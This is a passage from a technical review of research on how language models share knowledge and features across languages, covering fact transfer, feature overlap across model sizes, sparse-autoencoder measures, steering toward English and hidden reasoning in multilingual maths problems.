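The first condition holds in real text, since Spanish writing mentions Spanish cities more than German writing does. Suppose Bern and Madrid are the only birthplaces and are equally common overall, but 75% of the people in language A were born in Bern and 75% of those in language B in Madrid. Before the model learns any individual's birthplace, its average cross-entropy loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Predicting from the language lowers the loss to 0.56, so training favours learning to tell the languages apart before learning the facts. Once the model has memorised who was born where, the language no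 longer improves its predictions, but traces of the separation between languages can remain.

Blum and colleagues tested how differences between the data in two languages affect transfer between them by adding new people to a dataset. In one version, the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages. In another, the same number of additions widened the existing differences. Transfer was consistently worse in the second version. Balancing the data helped even when no fact appeared in both languages, so models can transfer facts between languages without seeing translations.

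The researchers made the language harder for the model to recognise by replacing whole-word tokens with single letters. The model then had to read several tokens to identify the language, whereas almost any word token had been enough. Next, the researchers wrote one language in capitals and the other in lower case, which made the languages easy to tell apart again without changing the tokenizer. Transfer was worse than when both were in lower case. This comparison is cleaner than the one between words and letters, because changing the tokenizer affects much else.

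More phrasings per language also improved transfer substantially, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not. Model size didn't matter much either, even when it ranged from a tenth to ten times the usual number of parameters. All these models had enough capacity to learn the facts, yet only some unified the languages. Sharing therefore does not require a shortage of capacity, at least in this small setting.

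The account seems at odds with BLOOM, which started out language-specific but still came to share many concepts. Part of the difference may be that each BLOOM concept occurs in thousands of varied sentences, while each birthplace in the tiny models is a single arbitrary fact with a few phrasings. The final outcomes also differ less than they appear to, since five sixths of BLOOM's best concept neurons were not shared between two languages. BLOOM's early separation may therefore have had lasting effects too.

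The artificial languages leave out much of what could help or hinder sharing. They have no common grammar, and they use the same tokens for names, cities and years. A model that has learned a birthplace in English must usually produce different tokens to state it in Persian, which these models never had to do.

### How well this carries over to real languages

Blum and colleagues use their account to explain why languages with the same script tend to share facts more reliably. In four open models with three to seven billion parameters, English facts were more consistent in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But when the source language was Chinese or Japanese, token overlap explained less than 1% of the variation. These languages share few tokens with most others, so there may have been little variation to explain.

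The result from Wu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this finding. Their labels made the language of every token unmistakable, yet transfer fell by only about a point. However, they tested whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another, a skill it can learn from many texts. The other study tested facts such as a person's birthplace, which a model has to store individually. How easily a model can recognise the language may matter more for facts than for skills.

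*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed how the open model OLMo-7B learned facts during pretraining. Whether the model recalled a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in the training text, whatever the language. The model could also recall some facts in languages where they were rare because it had learned them in English, especially facts involving names. Both effects appeared early in training.

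*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian, which has a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it. To measure transfer, the researchers altered the training data so that the model couldn't learn the answers in other ways. Only a small fraction of the facts it had learned in English carried over. Most of these were general facts, while facts about Persian culture or places transferred much less often. Blum and colleagues would predict a low total for a language so easy to recognise. The low total could also come from learning the languages one after the other, which gives the model less opportunity to develop shared representations from the start.

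### Models that never meet a second language

Comparing models that are each trained on a single language can show how much similarity comes from the texts alone. Zhou and colleagues compared such models trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. The CKA between languages, which measures how similarly two models arrange translated sentences, rose with each increase in the amount of text.

The step from 10 to 100 megabytes is hard to interpret because the models also grew from 39 to 125 million parameters, and CKA can rise with model width alone. The other two steps kept model size constant, so more data did make the arrangements more alike. Languages with similar grammar also had more similar arrangements. With the most data, CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

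Zhou and colleagues fitted each rotation between two models on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences. The closest hidden state in the other model belonged to the right translation in 89% of cases after rotation, compared with 0.2% before. More flexible transformations brought the hidden states closer together but matched fewer sentences to their translations.

The test on capital cities, which inserted rotated English hidden states into the German model, also worked with French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. The capital of the English model's country became more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 76% to 98% when the inserted state came from the same model and about 50% when it was random. The paper describes this as flipping the answer, but it counts any increase in probability as a success, even if the model's first choice stays the same.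 The researchers also chose the starting layer that worked best for each language, which somewhat inflates the figures.

In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) found a weaker similarity between separate BERT models for English, Chinese and French. They fitted a rotation from one model's hidden states to another's on half of about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince*, then tested it on the rest. The correlation between the rotated hidden states and those of the other model rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.12 in the last. These values are relative to untrained models, so the models' shared architecture alone doesn't explain them.

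The team also used brain scans of 113 people who listened to the audiobook in their native language. They trained a statistical model to predict an English listener's brain activity from the English BERT's hidden states, and its predictions also fitted the brain activity of French and Chinese listeners. The fit was slightly weaker across languages than within one, particularly in areas that process speech sounds. This suggests that the language models and the listeners respond to some of the same content, though not that they represent it in the same way.

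These results support the idea that training on similar texts produces similar arrangements of concepts. They also imply that training on several languages together only has to align these arrangements along the same directions. This alignment can fail, as it did in the large BERT that represented English and Fake-English separately.

### How a second language changes English

If two languages share concepts, learning one should also change how a model represents the other. A Chinese wedding dress is traditionally red, for example, so training on Chinese text might weaken the model's association between the English concept "wedding dress" and white. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) looked for such changes in 40 models of the same design, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others alternated between English and one of eight other languages.

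The researchers rotated one model's hidden states to match another's on 3,000 common English words. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white to red. A concept's position is

position = x · u

where x is its hidden state and u is a direction of length 1 from one end of the contrast to the other. The measure of change is the average difference in position between a bilingual and an English-only model, minus the average difference between English-only models that started from different random parameters. If these differences are 0.5 and 0.2, the second language accounts for an excess of 0.3.

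The median excess was 0.16 when both models had seen the same amount of English, and 0.18 when their English texts also differed. It was 0.53 and 0.32 when the models had equal total training, but the bilingual model had then seen only half as much English, so the smaller figures are better evidence for an effect of the second language. On average, the effect was largest in the middle layers, where models also share the most.

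The effect was present in every saved copy, from the first at 500 steps to the end of training at 3,000 steps, or about 100 million tokens. The training run was too short to show whether much more English text would remove it.

Other measures changed less. The excess change in concepts' nearest neighbours was only 0.015, smaller than for the token embeddings at the input, so the second language seems to shift concepts without changing their nearest neighbours much. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. They trained each bilingual combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

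The comparisons can't show that meaning carried over from the second language. In the fairest one, the bilingual model had twice as much training in total, and its English concepts may have shifted because another language competed for the same parameters. Training another model on computer code for the extra steps would help separate these explanations. If Chinese changed where "wedding dress" falls on a scale from white to red in repeated runs and code did not, the case for a shared concept would be much stronger.

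## Whether larger models share more features across languages

Anthropic's claim that "shared circuitry increases with model scale" comes from one experiment on two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. Other researchers have measured sharing in open models of different sizes, with more mixed results.

### Anthropic's comparison of two models

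Lindsey and colleagues ran the same paragraphs through both models, along with French and Chinese translations made by Claude. At each layer, they compared the feature overlap between translations with the baseline overlap between unrelated texts, for English-French, English-Chinese, and French-Chinese pairs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had higher feature overlap between languages than the smaller model, especially for the two pairs that include Chinese. This suggests that the additional sharing has more to do with meaning than with spelling, since a model that was only better at using common spellings should have gained the most on English and French.

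The smaller model may also have been poor at Chinese. A model trained on little Chinese text has few detailed features to activate on a Chinese paragraph, so the overlap with English will be low whatever the model's size. English and French may already have overlapped a good deal in the smaller model, leaving less room for an increase.

The baseline determines how impressive "more than twice" is. In both cases of this invented example, translations overlap 2.2 times as much in the larger model as in the smaller one.

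| Model | Translations | Unrelated texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Larger model, case A | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Larger model, case B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The overlap due to common content has doubled in case A but hasn't changed in case B, where the larger model just has more features that are active on almost any text. Lindsey and colleagues measured a baseline, but Anthropic's summary gives the ratio without it and doesn't specify the layers. The summary's word "circuitry" also overstates the result, because this experiment recorded which features were active but not the connections between them.

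The summary omits the smaller model's name, both parameter counts, and any description of the dictionaries. Dictionary size matters because larger dictionaries lowered the overlaps in Karne's tests on Gemma 3 27B. If Haiku had the larger dictionary, this effect would have lowered its measured overlap, and the real difference between the models could be bigger than Anthropic reported. But if the smaller model's dictionary was less accurate, it could have missed shared concepts and exaggerated the difference.

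Comparing two models can show that sharing can vary a lot, but it can't establish a trend with size. Any other difference between the models, such as the amount of Chinese in their training data, can't be separated from the effect of size. The comparison also doesn't show how much two models of the same size would differ by chance. Even if size is the cause, sharing might level off in larger models, or fall once a model has more capacity than its training text requires.

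### Newer models and larger models

A company's larger models are often also its newer ones, so comparing generations at the same size helps. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They define a neuron as a single row or column in a model's tables of parameters.

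For each language, the researchers looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changes the model's output on every sentence:

‖output − output without the neuron‖ ≥ σ

where σ is a fixed threshold. They used 1,000 web sentences in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili) and a faster method that avoids removing the neurons one by one. A neuron that passes in all six languages is "shared". If it passes in a language but not in all six, it is "exclusive" to that language. The measure is then

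shared-neuron ratio = (number of shared neurons) / (average number of exclusive neurons per language)

If a model has 3,000 shared neurons and an average of 2,000 exclusive ones per language, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons is 1.5, and 60% of the 5,000 neurons for a typical language are shared. Doubling the ratio to 3 raises that percentage only to 75%.

"Exclusive" is also a misleading name, because a neuron that passes in every language except Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the other five. A new model could therefore have a higher ratio just because it is better at Swahili, even if the relationship between its English and French neurons is the same as before.

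Chen and colleagues found that the ratio rose steadily with each new generation of similarly sized models, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. Within such groups, its correlation with performance on multilingual tests averaged 0.92. In a group of three models, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight, but it is less likely to produce the same pattern in several groups.

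Parameter count can't explain this rise, because it hardly changed within a group. More or better multilingual training data is a likely cause, although the study did not test it. Comparing an old, small model with a new, large one could therefore mislead, because sharing would appear to grow with size even if the whole increase came from the change of generation.

A second measure in the same study comes closer to a test of size. It compares the damage from switching off the two kinds of neuron:

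importance = (rise in perplexity per shared neuron removed) / (rise in perplexity per exclusive neuron removed)

Chen and colleagues measure the importance of shared neurons by comparing how much perplexity rises after removing them with how much it rises after removing exclusive neurons. If removing 1,000 shared neurons raises perplexity by 50 and removing 1,000 exclusive neurons raises it by 5, the importance is 10. They average the importance over the languages and take a logarithm to get a "language-agnostic score". They describe the score as low for Llama 3.2 1B, medium for Llama 3.2 3B and high for Llama 3.1 8B.

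The scale claim predicts this order, but there are only three models, from two releases. It is also unclear how the score relates to meaning. The sentences in the different languages were not translations of each other, and there was no equivalent of the unrelated-text baseline. A neuron that the model needs for any text would count as shared, and removing it would do great damage, whether or not it represents a concept. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons are important, but this doesn't show what they do.

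Chen and colleagues also trained the three Llama models further on general text, changing only one group of neurons at a time. They expected further training to improve the 8B model's shared neurons very little. On translated maths problems, training the exclusive neurons raised average accuracy by 4.2 points in the 1B model, 3.6 in the 3B model and 4.0 in the 8B model, so the benefit hardly depended on size. Training the shared neurons raised it by 3.1 points in the 1B model and 5.7 in the 3B model. These differences are hard to interpret because individual results were noisy. For example, training randomly chosen neurons in the 3B model raised accuracy in German by 6 points.

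### Different sizes of the same model

Comparisons within one generation of a model family avoid many of these problems. Karne repeated the overlap experiment with 300 translated sentences on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries for all three models had 16,384 features at each layer, and the number of features active at a time was similar across the models.

At every size, changing the alphabet altered the features less than changing the language, and texts with the same meaning overlapped well above the baseline. The baselines were nearly identical across the three models, so the problem in case B of the invented example does not arise. Karne presents this as a check that the findings hold at other sizes, not as a test of whether sharing grows, and does not claim an increase. Karne might not have mentioned a modest increase, but would probably have noticed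 if the 27B model had shared twice as much as the 1B model.

The choice of dictionaries makes this result more informative. Each model's dictionary has the same number of features, so the 27B model is probably described most coarsely. Smaller dictionaries gave higher overlaps in the 27B model, so using equal sizes should, if anything, have made sharing appear to grow with model size.

At all three sizes, features also tended to drop out in Serbian, especially in Cyrillic, and the gap between the Cyrillic and Latin scripts widened in later layers. Increasing model size within this range did not remove this dependence on script.

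Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 as they solved maths problems from a set of 250 school exercises in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model wrote a solution in each language, and the researchers kept only the problems that the model solved correctly in all six. At each chosen layer, they then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that keeps the 128 most active features for each token.

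Their measure is the shared fraction:

shared fraction = (features active in both languages) / 128

Because both texts have the same number of active features, a shared fraction s corresponds to an overlap of s / (2 − s). A shared fraction of 50% is an overlap of 0.33, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether the shared features have the same effect in both languages. For features that were active in both solutions to a problem, they replaced the values in one language with those from the other and let the model continue. If the features are interchangeable, the output should hardly change. The table shows the results for the two models as simple averages over the layers studied.

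| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in all six languages | 151 | 202 |
| Layers examined | 16 to 26 | 21 to 34 |
| Shared fraction, lowest to highest layer score | 11–62% | 13–51% |
| Shared fraction, average | 27% | 28% |
| Change in output per swapped feature, average | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Swaps that changed the most likely next token, average | 26% | 25% |

The change in output is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) minus the change from swaps within one language.

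The two models share about the same fraction of their features on average, and the highest fraction is in the smaller one. Swapping a feature changed the larger model's output less on average, so size might make shared features work more alike across languages without increasing their number. But most of this difference came from the earlier of the layers examined, and the swaps changed the top prediction about equally often in both models.

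The result has limited bearing on Anthropic's claim because the larger model has only about 2.4 times as many parameters as the smaller one. The study also kept only the problems that a model solved in every language, which could hide an effect of size. If the smaller model failed some problems in Chinese because it shared too little between Chinese and English, the study would have excluded those problems.

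Results on shared grammar are similarly mixed. Gidi and colleagues mapped the attention heads that make verbs agree with their subjects, and checked for an effect of model size in a smaller set of 16 languages. They compared five BLOOM models (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), three Qwen2 models (0.5 to 7 billion) and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion). The maps for different languages became more similar as models grew in some families, but in others the similarity levelled off or changed little. Better performance in a language was not reliably associated with more sharing.

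The study used only prompts that a model completed correctly, which may affect this comparison. In the main analysis, a language needed at least 50 such prompts to be included. If the same rule applied here, larger models could have qualified in more languages, including some they handle less well, which would lower their average. Comparing all sizes on the same languages and verbs would avoid the problem.

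### Families can differ more than sizes

Bogdanov and Huang found much larger differences between model families than between the two Qwen models. The shared fraction was 4 to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B, 1 to 17% in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and 87 to 96% in Gemma 3 4B. These models are similar in size, so size is not the main reason for the differences in this sample. The researchers suggest that architecture matters more than scale, but the families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, so the differences can't be attributed to architecture alone.

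In Gemma 3 4B, about 90% of the active features were shared even between solutions to different problems, so these results do not show that Gemma represents nearly everything in a language-agnostic way. Gemma's advantage would almost disappear if it were measured against a baseline of unrelated text. The most consistently shared features in the study responded to punctuation at the end of a sentence, phrases that introduce an answer and markers of a new step in the reasoning, which many solutions to school maths problems have in common.

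Karne's results confirm that the high figure is not typical of Gemma. A shared fraction of 90% is equivalent to an overlap of 0.82, but unrelated English and Russian sentences had an overlap of only 0.13 in Gemma 3 27B, and nearly the same in the 1B and 12B models. The two studies used different dictionaries and texts, which probably explain far more of the gap than the difference between 4 and 27 billion parameters.

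Comparing one model from each of two families can suggest a misleading trend with size. The average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B, which is more than three times as large. But the models also had different tokenizers and SAEs, so the difference in overlap is little evidence about the effect of size.

The MEXA scores that Kargaran and colleagues published for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same limitation. A fair test of the effect of size with MEXA would compare models from one family on the same sentences.

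### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Models | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and one smaller model | Feature overlap between translations | Unrelated paragraphs | Higher in the larger model |
| Chen and colleagues | Successive generations of similar size | Shared-neuron ratio | None | Rises with generation; does not test size |
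| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Importance of shared neurons | Exclusive neurons | Rises with size, across two releases |
| Karne | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Feature overlap between texts with the same content | Unrelated sentences | Same pattern at every size; no claim of a rise |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Shared fraction of active features | None for the fraction itself | About equal on average |
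| Gidi and colleagues | BLOOM 560M to 7.1B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen2 0.5B to 7B | Similarity of maps of attention heads | None | Rises in some families, not in others |

Anthropic's comparison shows the clearest increase, but it covers the fewest models and gives the least information about them. The comparisons within one generation of models are better controlled, and none shows a consistent increase in the number of shared features. They do not refute Anthropic's result, because they cover other models and mostly use other measures. Karne's measure is the most similar, but it is taken at the end of single sentences, whereas Anthropic counted every feature active in a whole paragraph. If larger models benefit more from context, tests on single sentences could miss part of the effect.

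Smaller experiments are also inconclusive. Dufter and Schütze's larger BERT model shared less across languages than their small one, and Blum and colleagues found little effect of size in tiny models trained on invented facts. But Harrasse and colleagues found no multilingual middle in their four-layer models. Size could therefore matter up to some minimum and much less beyond it.

### What else changes with size

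Developers often train larger models on more text. If 0.1% of the training data is Chinese, training on one trillion tokens includes one billion tokens of Chinese, and training on ten trillion includes ten billion. More training can increase sharing even when the parameter count stays the same. Gidi and colleagues compared saved copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model from step 1,000 to step 300,000 and found that its agreement heads tended to become more similar across languages, though not equally for every pair.

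A newer tokenizer may split Chinese or Arabic words into fewer pieces, and von Rad and colleagues found that this can make translations easier to match in the early and middle layers. If the two Claude models had different tokenizers, this could have contributed to the larger gains for Chinese.

Larger models usually have more layers, which affects any average over layers. Suppose every model uses its first three and last three layers to handle particular words, and translations overlap no more than unrelated texts do in those layers. In all other layers, the overlap between translations is 0.30 higher than between unrelated texts. The average difference is then 0.15 for a 12-layer model and 0.26 for a 48-layer model. The larger model looks much more multilingual, although none of its layers shares more features across languages than the smaller model's middle layers do.

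Changing the SAE's dictionary can more than double the measured fraction of shared features, even when the model stays the same. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second SAE for each layer with an extra objective that rewarded similar descriptions of solutions to the same problem. At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the shared fraction rose from 17% to 41%. Anthropic did not use this objective, so it does not explain Anthropic's result.

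An SAE that makes two languages look more alike also does not necessarily give a better description of how the model processes them. In Gemma 3 4B, the second SAE raised CKA at every layer, but swapping its shared features disrupted the output more than swapping those of the ordinary SAE.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to follow instructions, and a smaller research model might not have had the same training. This difference probably matters little when comparing the two. Gidi and colleagues compared five models with versions of them trained to follow instructions and found no consistent change in how similar the languages were inside the models, at least for verb agreement.

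### An experiment that would isolate parameter count

Researchers would need to train the models themselves, for example at five sizes from about 100 million to 10 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer and the same texts in the same order. At least three training runs per size, from different random starting values, would show how much sharing varies by chance. The largest models would be expensive, but an academic group could afford the smaller half of the range, since Harrasse and colleagues have already trained several five-language models with 178 million parameters.

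The experiment needs two versions that differ in how much text the models are trained on. In the first, every model sees the same number of tokens, which isolates the effect of parameter count. In the second, the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, as it often does in practice. This would show whether adding text along with parameters produces an increase in shared features that size alone does not.

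A larger model must be deeper, wider or both. To separate the effects of depth and width, researchers could train a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with equal parameter counts at one or two sizes. They should compare layers at the same relative depth and report the best layer as well as the average.

No single choice of dictionary allows a fair comparison across all models. One solution is to train several dictionaries for each model, some with a fixed number of features and others with a number that grows with the model, then compare those that reconstruct the hidden states equally well. If the trend in feature sharing changes direction depending on the dictionary, researchers can't safely attribute it to the models.

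For the test texts, professional translations would be better than ones written by a related model. The texts should also include paraphrases within each language, to serve as an upper reference point. A score that uses them is

relative sharing = (translations − unrelated texts in the two languages) / (paraphrases − unrelated texts in one language)

where each term is a feature overlap. A score of 1 would mean that changing the language matters no more than changing the wording. With Karne's averages for Gemma 3 27B, the score would be (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.63 − 0.13), or 0.52, if unrelated English sentences overlapped no more than unrelated English and Russian ones. They probably overlap more than that, and with 0.25 the score would be 0.68.

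Finally, the researchers should swap shared features between languages at every model size, as Bogdanov and Huang did, because a larger model could have more shared features that make little difference to its output.

In the version with a fixed amount of text, relative sharing should fall as models grow if they share mainly because they are short of capacity, but rise if larger models are better at finding what languages have in common. A rise that also appeared in the swaps would be good evidence for Anthropic's claim. If sharing rose only when the amount of text grew too, the claim would still describe many models that companies release, but parameter count would not be the cause.

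## Whether larger models use the same knowledge in every language

A model can represent Peru with the same features in English and Swahili but name the right capital only in English. The shared features may be too weak in Swahili to affect the answer, or later layers may not connect them to the capital. So feature overlap alone can't show whether a model uses the same knowledge in every language, and researchers also have to compare its answers across languages.

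### Measuring agreement between answers

Lim and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used three multilingual sets of multiple-choice questions. Belebele tests reading in 122 languages, mMMLU tests knowledge and problem solving in 15, and mHellaSwag, which covers 10, tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text.

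For each question, the model ranks the four answers by probability. The consistency of two languages is the rank correlation between their rankings, which for one question is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference in an answer's rank and n is the number of answers. If French swaps the second and third answers in the English ranking, ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. With four answers to every question, the overall consistency is the average of these values.

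Another measure counts correct answers:

positive transfer from A to B = (questions right in both A and B) / (questions right in A)

If a model gets 60 questions right in English and 45 of those right in Swahili, positive transfer from English to Swahili is 0.75. Negative transfer is the share of wrong answers in one language that the model repeats in the other. Qwen 2.5 3B had the following averages.

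| Questions | Accuracy | Consistency | Positive transfer | Negative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 51.7% | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| mMMLU | 47.8% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| mHellaSwag | 52.9% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

If the model's answers in different languages were unrelated, average positive transfer would equal average accuracy, which is 0.52 on Belebele. The measured transfer is 0.60, only a little higher. Even that difference doesn't prove that the languages share knowledge, because a question that is easy in English is probably easy in Swahili too.

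Repeated mistakes are better evidence that a model uses the same knowledge across languages. If errors in different languages were unrelated and spread evenly over the three wrong answers, negative transfer would be about 0.16 on Belebele and 0.17 on mMMLU, well below the measured 0.28 and 0.44. But a model could also repeat mistakes because the same wrong answer seems plausible in every language, or because it tends to choose "A".

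Larger models were more accurate, but Lim and colleagues report little gain in consistency and transfer for the increase in size. The consistency measure may be partly responsible. A model that always ranks the right answer first in both languages but orders the three wrong answers at random has an expected consistency of only 0.6, although it gives the same answer every time. Positive transfer, by contrast, can be high even if the languages share nothing. A model with 90% accuracy in each of two languages must get at least 80% of the questions right in both, so its positive transfer is at least 0.89.

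In Gemma 2 9B, positive transfer on mMMLU was higher between related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali or Spanish and Italian. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, had higher transfer with European languages than with Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Even the larger models transferred little knowledge from other languages to Yoruba.

### Larger models stay closer to the language of the question

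Lim and colleagues used the logit lens at every fourth layer to see what happens before the model answers. Their log ratio is positive when the hidden state is closer to the answers in the question's language than to the same answers in English.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the ratio was below zero in the middle layers, so the hidden states were closer to English. In Gemma 2 27B, they were closer to the question's own language from layer 22 onwards. The same happened at around layer 4 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 40 in Qwen 2.5 32B. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B Qwen model behaved like the larger models and the 9B Gemma model like the smaller ones.

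In two-dimensional plots of the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38 of Gemma 2 9B, though Yoruba stayed apart. In the 27B model, the languages overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then the hidden states clustered more tightly by language.

Lim and colleagues argue that moving away from English makes it harder for a model to use what it knows in other languages. They base this on the correlation, across languages, between the log ratio and the positive transfer a language receives.

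| Model | mMMLU | mHellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Most of the correlations are negative, so languages whose hidden states are closer to their own words receive less transfer. The paper concludes that this effect is weaker in larger models, perhaps because they have room to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. The mMMLU results support this conclusion, as do the Belebele results for Qwen, where the correlation goes from −0.5 in the 3B model to −0.1 and then 0.0 in the larger ones. The mHellaSwag results don't, since the correlation is as strong in Qwen 32B as in Qwen 3B.

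These correlations are uncertain because one test covered only 15 languages and another only 10. They also can't show that the log ratio affects transfer. A language with little training data might have both a high ratio and poor transfer because the model never learned to connect words in that language to its stored knowledge.

### Pushing the hidden states towards English

An intervention gets closer to cause and effect. For each language, Lim and colleagues took 50 questions and averaged the difference between the hidden states for the English version and the translation, at the last token of the prompt. They then added this direction to the hidden state on new questions:

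h′ = h + γ · average(h_English − h_translation)

A positive γ moves the hidden state towards English, and a negative γ moves it away.

In Gemma 2 2B, moving towards English made the model's answers more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, with the best accuracy at γ between 2 and 3. Moving away from English made the answers more divergent and much less accurate. These opposite effects show that the direction of the change matters, since changes of the same size should otherwise do similar harm.

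Steering helped most in the middle layers and, on Belebele, in Latin-alphabet languages where accuracy was low. It helped larger models less. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it seemed to make answers on two of the benchmarks more consistent with English but somewhat less accurate. The larger models may have had less room to improve, as the team suggests, or adding a fixed direction may work less well on them.

An English-like hidden state can improve a small model's answers, but the results don't show why. The English direction contains every average difference between English and translated prompts, including any difference in how well the model identifies the kind of answer required. If a Swahili prompt gives the model a weaker signal to reply with a letter, adding the English direction could strengthen that signal without giving the model access to any new knowledge.

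### Whether this contradicts a growth in shared features

Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to leave the shared representation, while Anthropic says that shared circuitry increases with scale. The two claims do not necessarily conflict, because the log ratio and feature overlap measure different things.

Overlap and the log ratio can both rise with scale, as an invented example shows. In a small model, an English question and its French translation each activate 40 features at some layer, and 16 are active in both, so the overlap is 16/64, or 0.25. In a larger model, each version also activates 40 features, but 24 are active in both, so the overlap is 24/56, or 0.43. If a few of the larger model's features that are active only for the French version strongly promote French words, its log ratio will be above zero, making it look more French despite the greater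 overlap.

The two-dimensional plots have a similar limitation, because they show only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and a strong language signal can dominate those directions. The clusters in Gemma 2 27B show that its hidden states differ clearly by language, but questions with the same meaning could still be close together in the many dimensions the plot leaves out.

To find a real conflict, researchers would have to measure both quantities in the same models, on the same questions and at the same layers. If the overlap between translations, compared with unrelated texts, fell from Gemma 2 2B to 27B while the log ratio rose, larger Gemma models would be sharing less in Anthropic's sense. A swap experiment, in which researchers take the features for an answer from an English question and add them to a Swahili one, would give stronger evidence. If this changed the Swahili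 answer in the small model but not in the large one, the large model would be using separate knowledge for the two languages.

Existing comparisons of overlap by model size are mixed, so there may be no conflict. On current evidence, the work of Lim and colleagues limits a different claim, that if a larger model shares more between languages, its middle layers must look more like English.

### Finding an answer before writing the reasoning

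Multiple-choice questions need only a one-letter answer, but on harder problems many newer models write out their reasoning first, and the answer can depend on that text as well as on the hidden states. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to separate the effects of the written reasoning and the hidden states in three versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all based on Qwen 2.5.

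The test used 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. The models first wrote a full solution in the language of the problem. The researchers then cut it off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and asked for the answer immediately. A right answer from a short piece of the solution suggests that the model worked out the rest internally, unless the piece already contains the answer. The score for hidden reasoning allows for this:

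score = area under a(r) · (1 − g(r)), for r from 0 to 1

Here a(r) is the accuracy after a fraction r of the solution, and g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the answer has already appeared in the text. If accuracy is 0.6 after 20% of the solution and the answer has already appeared in a quarter of the correct cases, that point contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

| Model | English | Average of the other ten languages | Telugu | Swahili |
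|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 32B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Larger models scored higher in every language. Swahili improved most in relative terms, with a score almost four times as high in the 32B model as in the 7B model. The gap between English and the average of the other languages fell from 0.12 in the 7B model to 0.08 in the 32B model, but this narrowing depends partly on the adjustment for visible answers. Without that adjustment, accuracy counts whether or not the answer has appeared, and the gap is 0.14 in the 7B model, 0.09 in the 14B model and 0.14 in the 32B model. The larger models clearly did more hidden reasoning in other languages, but the evidence that those languages caught up with English is weaker.

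The effect almost disappeared on competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. No model, not even the 32B one, scored above 0.06 in any language. The models may also have memorised some of the school problems, which are translations of a well-known English collection. Liu and colleagues found partial memorisation but still saw hidden reasoning in languages with plenty of training data.

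They also used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers. Its path was similar across languages and resembled the English one, especially in languages with much training data and on problems the model solved. Because the answers are numbers, this comparison doesn't depend on whether a French or an English word ranks higher. But looking at solved problems makes similar paths more likely, because the hidden states must all end up producing the same number.

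Liu and colleagues describe the common path as centred on English. This description and the low Swahili scores suggest that a model can have a shared way of solving a problem but be worse at using it when the problem is in Swahili.

### A fact the model reaches in English but not in Italian

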